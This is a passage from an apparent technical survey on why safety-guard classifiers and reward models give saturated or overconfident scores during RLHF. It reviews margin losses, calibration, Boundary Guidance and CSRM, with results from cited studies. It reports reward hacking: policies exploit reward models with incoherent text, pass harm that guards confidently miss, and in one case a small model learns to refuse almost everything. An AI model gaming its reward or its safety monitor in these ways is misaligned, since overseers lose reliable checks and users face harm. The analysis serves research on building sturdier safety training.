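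They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data for new reward models, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. Policies trained on the resulting rewards kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. The process took about three times as much computing power as ordinary training. Accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark hardly changed, going from 85.4% to 85.1%. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate. This matters for guards because many of their confident misses are shared.

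Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of adversarial training. The one closest to Kawar and colleagues' recipe alters the vectors that represent the tokens. An attack that swaps tokens to raise the score of a worse response succeeded against 95.3% of responses before this training and 92.7% after it. Combining four kinds of training lowered the figure to 64.7%, but an attack with more natural word choices still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Policies trained on the combined model's reward drifted less from the starting model. With medium-strength training and the weaker KL penalty, they won slightly more comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary reward than they lost (46.3% to 42.6%).

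Developers have begun to train guards this way too. *DARWIN* (2026) starts from Qwen3Guard and trains it on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts. This can remove confident misses that the attacks uncover, but correcting verdicts doesn't by itself spread out the scores of texts the guard already labels correctly.

Some methods penalize differences in score directly. *reWordBench* (2025) penalizes the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and reports that this also helps with other changes in wording. However, Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave only weak and inconsistent protection against deliberate attacks. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalizes differences between the scores at neighbouring tokens, which reduced noise. That might help with the guards Lek and colleagues observed, which jump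 to near certainty at one suspicious phrase. But both penalties are zero for a score that never changes, so neither discourages saturation.

A penalty in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to what a saturated guard needs. It penalizes differences in reward that aren't proportional to the distance between states, which in principle discourages scores that are too flat or that jump. The method is for tasks with a visible goal, where states closer to the goal are usually closer to success. Harm has no such obvious measure of distance. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, adding one sentence about public records to the helpful refusal would change few words but make the response harmful.

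## Do margin losses fix the problem?

Margin losses fix at most part of the problem. They can widen the gaps between a scorer's logits, but if the optimizer receives only the probability, wider gaps can put more responses on the flat ends of the sigmoid.

Researchers use "margin" for two distances. A pairwise margin is the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use it to train the scorer to tell responses apart more easily. A threshold margin is the distance between one response's score and the cutoff for "unsafe". Developers can use it as a reward for the policy, but this reward favours responses with extreme scores.

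### How a pairwise margin works

Let Δ be the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), and a margin m changes it to

−log σ(Δ − m)

The size of its gradient with respect to Δ is σ(m − Δ).

| Score difference Δ | Gradient with m = 0 | Gradient with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.5 |
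| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 |

Without a margin, the gradient has fallen to 0.047 by the time the two scores differ by 3, so training has almost stopped pushing them apart. With a margin of 3, the gradient at that point is about ten times as large, and it doesn't fall to 0.047 until the difference reaches 6.

A margin does little for pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order by a wide gap, because the ordinary loss already gives them nearly the largest possible gradient. It mainly increases the gradient for close pairs and for pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly. A margin is therefore a poor remedy for confident misses, which need to be in the training data with correct labels.

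### Wider gaps in logits and probabilities

A scorer can satisfy a larger margin just by scaling up all its scores. For example, training with a margin could double its logits for a harmful response, a curt refusal and a helpful refusal from −2, 1 and 3 to −4, 2 and 6.

| Pair | Logit gap | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response and curt refusal | 3 → 6 | 0.61 → 0.86 |
| Curt refusal and helpful refusal | 2 → 4 | 0.22 → 0.12 |

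Optimizing on the probability now gives a stronger signal against the harmful response but a weaker one for choosing between the refusals. With the logit, the gap is wider in both cases.

Even when the reward is a logit, multiplying every score by the same factor adds no information. GRPO's normalization cancels the factor. Without normalization, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the weight of the KL penalty. A margin improves the reward itself only if it changes the order of the responses or their relative spacing.

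*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chatbots, describes a test of margins in a reward model for helpfulness. Annotators used a four-point scale to rate how much better the preferred response was, and clearer preferences got larger margins, up to 1 in one version and up to 3 in another. Average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the smaller margins and 62.9% with the larger ones. The larger margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it on the closest pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%.

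Margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. Meta's team warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts. In their PPO training, they converted the probabilities back to logits and standardized them, which avoided the flat ends of the sigmoid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they later dropped the margin because it helped less as the training data grew.

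Llama 2's safety reward model shows that training a model to separate safe from unsafe responses does little to help it rank the safe ones. The team added a loss term for this separation. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of unsafe responses the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. But when both responses in a pair were safe, its accuracy at picking the preferred one rose only from 56.0% to 56.9%, where chance is 50%.

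### Fixed and adaptive margins

An adaptive margin varies from pair to pair. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart. It computes a cost for two responses by averaging their similarity and 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between their scores. The cost is high when the texts are alike and the scorer barely separates them. A matching procedure called optimal transport then combines these costs across a batch to set each pair's margin.

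Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use larger margins for stronger preferences. A labeller judges which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and the score gap in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. They add these margins to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the margin applies to the policy's own loss. The score is based on how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the starting model. They had to cap the margins because unbounded ones made training unstable.

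The table shows how often models from the two studies ranked pairs correctly. The safety pairs come from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Model and margin | Pairs like the training data | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, no margin | 68.8% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2B reward model, fixed margin of 1 | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2B reward model, adaptive margin | 73.8% | 80.8% |
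| Llama-3.2-3B policy, no margin | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B policy, fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B policy, adaptive, strong preferences sampled more | 71.1% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B policy, adaptive, all pairs sampled equally | 80.0% | 81.3% |

A fixed margin made little difference on ordinary pairs and slightly lowered accuracy on safety pairs. Adaptive margins raised safety accuracy by 10 to 21 points, but margins may not be essential to that gain, since a method that regularizes the reward model's internal representations reached 77.9% on the same safety pairs as the Gemma model. In a more realistic test by Chittepu and colleagues, with 5,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1-mini, safety accuracy was 62.5% with the adaptive margin and 64.1% without a margin.

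Better ranking also didn't reliably produce better responses. The policy with 80.0% accuracy beat the no-margin policy in 57.8% of comparisons, while the one with 71.1% accuracy won 62.4%. Similarly, in *SimPO* (2024), another method that trains the policy directly, raising the margin kept improving ranking accuracy, but the win rate rose and then fell. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) applied SimPO to a small summarization model and found that larger margins worsened overoptimization.

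Li and colleagues also used their reward model for best-of-N sampling. Response quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, kept rising up to about 400 samples, whereas it levelled off or fell with several other reward models. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so this benefit must come from better ranking, not wider gaps. PPO training with their reward model led to an average score of 58.6 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for an existing reward model, but none of the nine measured safety.

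Researchers disagree about which pairs should get large margins. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses larger margins when the model is more confident that the preferred response is better, which is nearly the opposite of favouring hard pairs. With this margin and extra training data, its model ranked role-play dialogues 13% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

For safety, giving hard pairs larger margins seems more useful. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, the harmful response that opens with a paragraph on privacy may look much like the helpful refusal, and a scorer that misses the difference would rate them equally. A rule based on the model's confidence might give this pair a small margin, while one based on difficulty would give it a large one. But even a margin of 1 raises the gradient for tied scores only from 0.5 to 0.73.

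Other methods try to limit the gap between scores, which a fixed margin encourages the model to widen. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) caps the difference between two responses' scores, because an uncontrolled score scale causes problems in reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps preference probabilities from reaching 1.

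### Logit margins in image classifiers

In image classification, the logit margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) found that several methods for making classifiers robust left these margins close to zero, which strong attacks exploited. The paper proposed a loss that scores each class separately for the hardest images. It proved that, in a simplified problem where training moves the logits directly, this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy.

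A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because the guaranteed tolerance to input changes is the margin divided by the sum of the two logits' Lipschitz bounds. Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and the bounds, so a margin of 8 with bounds of 30 each guarantees the same tolerance as a margin of 4 with bounds of 15 each.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (Li, Li et al., 2020) therefore combines a margin with limits on the size of the logits. The loss is zero once the probability of the correct class exceeds that of every other class by a margin ξ. For a guard with two verdicts and a ξ of 0.9, training would stop increasing the correct verdict's probability when it reached 0.95, or a logit of about 2.9, which would limit saturation.

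But their loss would do little to correct confident misses. With two verdicts, the gradient with respect to the correct verdict's logit has size 2p(1 − p), where p is the correct verdict's probability. If the guard gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.001, the gradient is about 0.002, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy.

### Boundary Guidance

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) uses the threshold margin as a reward for the policy. Its method, Boundary Guidance, is for a language model whose responses always pass through a filter. The filter estimates the probability t that a response is unsafe and replaces the response with a refusal if t reaches a threshold. Training a policy only to get past the filter can leave its responses just below the threshold, where the filter's classifications are least certain.

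They argue that the combined system does worst at the threshold, given three assumptions:

- showing a response never becomes more valuable as t rises
- blocking a response never becomes less valuable as t rises
- the threshold is set where showing and blocking are equally valuable

The system shows responses below the threshold and blocks those above it. As t rises, showing a response never becomes more valuable and blocking it never becomes less valuable, so the system's value is lowest at the threshold.

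For example, suppose that a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and t is the true probability of harm. Showing the response is then worth 1 − 2t on average and blocking it is worth 2t − 1, so the better choice is worth 2|t − 0.5|. That is 0 at a score of 0.5 and 0.8 at a score of 0.1 or 0.9. Ball and Haupt's reward has the same shape:

reward = helpfulness score + |t − 0.5|

The assumption about blocking is weaker than it looks. A user who receives a refusal gains nothing from the hidden response being blatantly harmful. If all blocked responses are worth the same, the theorem still holds, but the system's value is constant above the threshold. The reward then rises as the policy's responses become more clearly unsafe, even though the only possible benefit is making them easier for the filter to catch.

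### Results with and without a helpfulness reward

Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter and a preference reward model for helpfulness. The 7,880 training prompts included 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3. Responses that the filter blocked were automatically given the lowest score on both scales.

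They also trained each model on |t − 0.5| alone. This guard-only version is the cleaner test because the helpfulness score was not rescaled, so it could outweigh the guard term, which never exceeds 0.5, when the two were combined.

| Model | Helpfulness: before, full reward, guard only | Harm: before, full reward, guard only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26, 1.40 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04, 0.03 |
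| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66, 2.67 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71, 2.80 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.05 |

The full reward reduced harm in every model and changed helpfulness only slightly in the three larger ones. With the guard-only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24, close to the minimum. Ball and Haupt suggest that the model was too small to optimize the reward properly. But this reward, like the Qwen team's guard-only reward, did nothing to discourage refusals.

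The three larger models became slightly more helpful on ordinary instructions and less helpful on harmful requests. Saturation may have preserved their helpfulness on ordinary instructions, because if those answers already had scores near 0, changing them would have gained little reward.

These gains depend on the judge and the guard. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the guard-only models, harm still fell in all four models, but helpfulness rose only for the 14-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness fell from 3.03 to 2.79 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.96 to 2.76 for Gemma. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B against ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller guard, GPT-4.1's helpfulness rating fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Each result comes from a single training run.

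### Why the reward also pays for clearly unsafe responses

Boundary Guidance deliberately rewards confident scores, whether they indicate a safe or an unsafe response. Responses with a t of 0.001 and 0.999 both earn 0.499. If a policy samples one response with a t of 0.02 and another with a t of 0.999, the guard-only reward is 0.480 for the safe response and 0.499 for the unsafe one. Training then favours the unsafe response, and GRPO's normalization can turn this small difference into a full-sized update.

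This can make sense if the model always runs behind its filter, because the filter can easily block a clearly unsafe response. It would be dangerous in a model that users can download and run without the filter. The harm ratings don't measure this danger, since they count every blocked response as harmless.

A variant of the reward shows that the filter may not catch enough harmful responses. For prompts that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded the policy for making its responses more clearly unsafe. After training, the filter blocked 305 of the 14-billion-parameter model's test responses, up from 33, but the whole system's harm rating rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Harm also rose for two of the other three models, and all four became less helpful. Some harmful responses got past the filter, including tips for cheating on a math exam.

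The standard reward has a related weakness when the guard confidently rates a harmful response as safe. In the hypothetical case, the guard rates all three responses as 0.999 safe, so each earns 0.499, including the one that helps the man find his former partner. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method, Boundary Guidance, could increase the kinds of harm that the guard confidently passes. A second judge might not catch this harm either if it receives only the responses that the first judge scores with low confidence, as in the arrangement that Lee and colleagues studied. Boundary Guidance trains the policy to produce fewer of these low-confidence responses.

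## Do calibrated scores fix the problem?

Calibration only partly fixes the problem. It makes a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, which can move overconfident scores off the flat ends of the sigmoid. But the usual method doesn't change how the classifier ranks responses, and scores stay saturated where the classifier's high confidence is accurate.

### Measuring calibration

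The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the verdict that the classifier chose. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions,

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

The table works through an invented set of 100 predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
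|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 90–100% | 70 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.133 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.168, or 16.8%, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for optimization. If 10% of responses are harmful and a guard gives every response a 0.1 probability of harm, its ECE is zero, but the scores can't be used to rank the responses. ECE also averages over all predictions, so confident misses like Jev's can have little effect on it when most verdicts are correct.

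### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before applying the sigmoid:

p = σ(s / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples. For an overconfident classifier, T is greater than 1.

Dividing by a temperature T of 4 reduces a logit of 8 to 2, and the probability of "safe" falls from 0.9997 to 0.88. The slope with respect to the original logit is now p(1 − p)/T, which rises from 0.00034 to 0.026, about 78 times as large. The lower probability also stays below 1 in bfloat16, where 0.9997 would round to 1. For borderline texts, however, the slope shrinks, falling from 0.25 to 0.06 at a logit of 0.

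How much dividing the logit by 4 helps depends on how the developer uses the score. It helps a method that follows the gradient of p, but it doesn't change a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, because the logit keeps its sign. Under GRPO, normalization cancels most of the change in scale.

The temperature T that best calibrates a guard may also leave its score flat. If a guard is right 99.97% of the time when its logit is 8, its confidence is already correct and T should stay near 1. If a guard is underconfident, calibration makes it more saturated.

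### Problems that remain after calibration

Temperature scaling can't correct a confident miss, because it never changes which response scores higher. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, a temperature of 4 would lower all three scores from 0.999 to about 0.85. The harmful response would still pass, with the same score as the two refusals.

Even a perfectly calibrated guard should give equal scores to all the responses a policy samples if they are equally likely to be safe. A calibrated probability also does not measure severity. If people would almost unanimously label both a mild insult and a detailed threat "unsafe", the guard should give both a probability near 1 of being unsafe.

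Training can also undo calibration. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 of a policy's responses a safety score of 0.95, and 950 of them are safe. If training makes the harmful responses ten times as common and the number of safe ones stays the same, 500 of the 1,450 responses will be harmful. Only about 66% will be safe, but each will still score 0.95. Something similar happened to the calibrated judges in Wang's mathematics experiments.

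### How well calibrated are current guards?

Lek and colleagues measured calibration on seven datasets they had kept out of their own guard's training. The table shows some of the results. Cross-entropy, in the last column, penalizes confident errors much more heavily than ECE does.

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a dataset | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9%, 16.0% | 0.33 |
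| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5%, 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1%, 23.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4%, 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2%, 26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3%, 65.4% | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two rather than predicting a verdict. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its cross-entropy, which suggests that Llama Guard 4's errors are far more confident. For a developer worried about confident misses, cross-entropy is more informative than ECE.

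The range of calibration error across datasets matters more for training than the average, because the policy being trained produces its own kind of text, and a guard's error on that text may differ greatly from its average. Liu and colleagues compared guards on answers that ten chatbots gave to jailbreak prompts. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Some of this variation may be chance, since each chatbot supplied only part of the test set. WildGuard also classified the jailbreak prompts themselves well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but was poorly calibrated on them, with an ECE of 34.9%.

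Calibration is even worse on unfamiliar formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on the action logs of AI agents and on custom rules, and every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these tests. They then trained a guard to be better calibrated. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, and penalized the guard when its confidence on one version differed from the probability it gave the correct label on the others. The penalty was larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Average ECE on the unfamiliar tests was 35 percentage points lower than for the small Qwen3Guard model they started from, but F1 was also 45 points higher, so much of the improvement in calibration may come from making fewer mistakes.

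*CorrectGuard* (2026) leaves the guard unchanged and trains a second model to estimate whether each verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%. The estimates still did well at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, so ranking can evidently hold up on new data even when calibration is poor.

Temperature scaling has helped guards only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of nine guards on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of them, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and rose by 3.1 points for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated. All nine still had an ECE above 14%. A temperature fitted on data closer to the test sets might do better, but a developer training a policy would have to keep refitting it as the policy changed.

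They also tried contextual calibration, which scores a blank input and corrects for the guard's bias on it. With two verdicts, this amounts to subtracting a constant from every logit. Llama Guard 3 rated a blank exchange 98.8% safe, a logit of 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 from a logit of 8 makes the slope about 78 times as large, the same gain that a T of 4 gives. But the correction made Llama Guard 3 worse calibrated on responses, raising its average ECE from 24.0% to 30.6%.

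### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

In a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jiang and colleagues describe the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which they trained specifically to give calibrated rewards. They designed it to avoid both the sharply peaked scores of guard classifiers and the flat scores they attribute to deliberating judges. But deliberation doesn't always flatten scores. Na's reasoning guard was almost completely saturated, and Jiang and colleagues also saw some deliberating judges become wrongly confident.

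CSRM scores the final response in a conversation against a set of written safety rules, so its score depends on the rules. In training, the model compares the same response under a stricter and a looser version of a rule, and learns to rate it safer under the looser one. This comparison takes the place of a separate calibration loss. To write the two versions, a language model lists kinds of violation within a category (severed body parts, for example, under violence), sorts them by severity, and drafts rules that ban more or fewer of them. A classifier then applies each pair of rules to real conversations, and the pair is kept only if the classifier almost always flags under the stricter rule what it flags under the looser one. When two of the researchers inspected 100 of these pairs, 85% had the intended order.

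Other training examples add a rule that a safe response would break, or drop the rule that an unsafe response broke, and change the label to match. The training data also includes 83,000 ordinary preference pairs. The loss can include a pairwise margin, but Jiang and colleagues set it to zero because larger margins worsened calibration in a test on a smaller model.

Calibration was measured with a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't depend on bin boundaries. Much of CSRM's training data came from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, but none came from CoSApien, a set of prompts with custom safety rules.

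| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0.169 |
| CSRM without rule pairs or changed rule sets | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| CSRM with rule pairs only | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.123 |
| CSRM, full version | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.076 |

CSRM's calibration error was one seventh of Llama Guard 3's on BeaverTails and less than half on CoSApien, but about the same on WildGuardMix. These figures are comparable only within the study. For Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.32.

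Jiang and colleagues credit the rule pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but their results support this only on WildGuardMix. On the other two datasets, adding the changed rule sets reduced the error more than adding the pairs did. The step that reduced the BeaverTails error to 0.017 also slightly worsened the ranking, lowering the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.980 to 0.965.

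### Training policies on CSRM

To test CSRM as a reward, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to follow five sets of rules from CoSApien, each written for a different kind of business. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. They compared CSRM with Llama Guard 3 and with a prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had fine-tuned to make CSRM.

One training method, REINFORCE++, is a policy-gradient method that normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. Each table cell gives results for Llama Guard 3, the prompted Llama model and CSRM, in that order. The combined score is safety multiplied by helpfulness, and higher is better throughout.

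| Rules, with REINFORCE++ | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.62, 0.92, 0.77 | 4.46, 3.80, 4.75 | 2.76, 3.48, 3.60 |
| Film production | 0.78, 0.87, 0.81 | 4.28, 3.49, 4.93 | 3.39, 3.11, 3.98 |
| Game development | 0.71, 0.87, 0.80 | 4.48, 3.59, 4.72 | 3.13, 3.10, 3.71 |
| Language learning | 0.71, 0.93, 0.83 | 4.48, 3.04, 4.71 | 3.13, 2.83, 3.88 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.84, 0.94, 0.85 | 4.53, 4.12, 4.89 | 3.84, 3.90, 4.17 |

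CSRM had the best combined score for every set of rules, but the prompted Llama model produced a safer policy in all five cases. CSRM won on helpfulness. (Llama Guard 3's results for game development and language learning are identical to three decimal places, so one row is probably a copying error.)

The other method, reward distillation, samples 100 responses per prompt in advance and pairs some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring. It then trains the policy so that its relative preference between the two responses in each pair matches the ratio of their rewards.

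| Rules, with distillation | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.58, 0.70, 0.70 | 4.98, 4.70, 4.65 | 2.83, 3.10, 3.15 |
| Film production | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 | 4.95, 4.54, 4.63 | 3.75, 3.63, 3.83 |
| Game development | 0.68, 0.94, 0.98 | 4.80, 3.57, 3.68 | 3.03, 3.38, 3.50 |
| Language learning | 0.71, 1.00, 0.99 | 4.73, 3.43, 3.99 | 3.37, 3.41, 3.65 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.77, 0.91, 0.91 | 4.71, 4.37, 4.57 | 3.59, 4.04, 4.21 |

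Here CSRM matched or nearly matched the prompted model on safety and was more helpful in four of the five cases. For most of the rules, its lead in the combined score was smaller than with REINFORCE++.

These gains are hard to attribute to calibration. Llama Guard 3 and the prompted Llama model had the same calibration error on CoSApien, 0.169, yet they trained very different policies. Llama Guard 3 more likely did poorly because it largely ignores custom rules. For instance, the publisher's rules forbid any mention of alcohol, which a general safety guard wouldn't normally flag. CSRM differed from Llama Guard 3 in its starting model, training data, response to rules and ability to rank responses, as well as in its calibration. The versions of CSRM with parts of the training removed were tested only on classification and ranking, so those results can't show which part helped the policies.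 Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't specifically study reward hacking.

One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the score's scale. For the publisher's rules, they multiplied CSRM's safety logits by various constants before training, which is equivalent to temperature scaling. They did this to adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness, not to improve calibration. CSRM gave a better trade-off than the other rewards across the range.

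Softening an overconfident guard can make a policy less safe unless the developer also adjusts the weight on helpfulness. Suppose a refusal has a safety logit of 8 and a harmful answer has one of −8. When the reward is safety times helpfulness, the harmful answer earns more only if it is about 3,000 times as helpful as the refusal. If both logits are divided by 4, it needs to be only 7.4 times as helpful, which is plausible if the refusal is curt.

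### Calibrating a classifier for image guidance

One test in image generation changes fewer things at once. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) fine-tuned the classifier that guides a diffusion model, adding a loss meant to improve calibration. For each image, the loss is √((c − a)² + 0.0001), where c is the classifier's confidence and a is 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 if not. Over 10,000 generated images, FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

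The paper doesn't report calibration error before or after fine-tuning, and the extra loss, as printed, doesn't reward calibration. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on some group of images. A confidence of 0.8 gives an average loss of about 0.32, while a confidence of 1 gives about 0.21. The extra loss therefore favors overconfidence, although the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which remains in the training objective, penalizes it. The small gain in FID may have nothing to do with better calibration.

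Javid and colleagues also changed the guidance without retraining the classifier. In one version, they added a term that pulls the classifier's prediction toward a target with 10% of its weight on the wanted class and the rest spread evenly over all classes. This keeps the gradient from vanishing when the classifier is confident. In a separate comparison with a different classifier, it lowered FID from 5.34 to 5.12, about as much as the fine-tuning had. Their best variant reached an FID of 2.13 on 50,000 images, compared with 2.19 for the same classifier with the earlier guidance.

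The same term would behave differently with a guard that has two verdicts. At the weight they used, it would outweigh the ordinary guidance once the probability of "safe" passed about 0.96, and push the text back toward "unsafe". That would give the optimizer a stopping point, but the gradient above 0.96 would no longer carry information about how to make the text safer.

### Clamping preference probabilities

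A preference reward model can also saturate during its own training, when the predicted probability that one response beats another approaches 1. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, encountered this while generating harmful text for safety testing. Their policy exploited the reward model with repetitive, incoherent text. They retrained the reward model with its preference probabilities clamped between 0.4 and 0.6. Policies trained on the new reward wrote text that was about 15% more coherent and stayed on task. The same language model ranked the training examples and graded the results, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's preferences.

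In Fang and colleagues' formula, clamping makes the gradient exactly zero outside the limits, because a clamped probability doesn't change when the scores change slightly. Training therefore stops widening the gap between two responses' scores once it reaches about 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. This contradicts their argument that clamping keeps the reward model's training out of the flat part of the sigmoid. The benefit more likely comes from limiting how far apart the scores can grow, which leaves the policy less to gain from an extreme response.

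The resulting probabilities are not calibrated, since the loss treats a preference that 95% of people share the same as one that 60% share. Clamping also stops the reward model from learning from its worst mistakes, because the gradient is zero when it ranks a pair in the wrong order by more than 0.41. A safety classifier trained this way would not learn from its confident misses.
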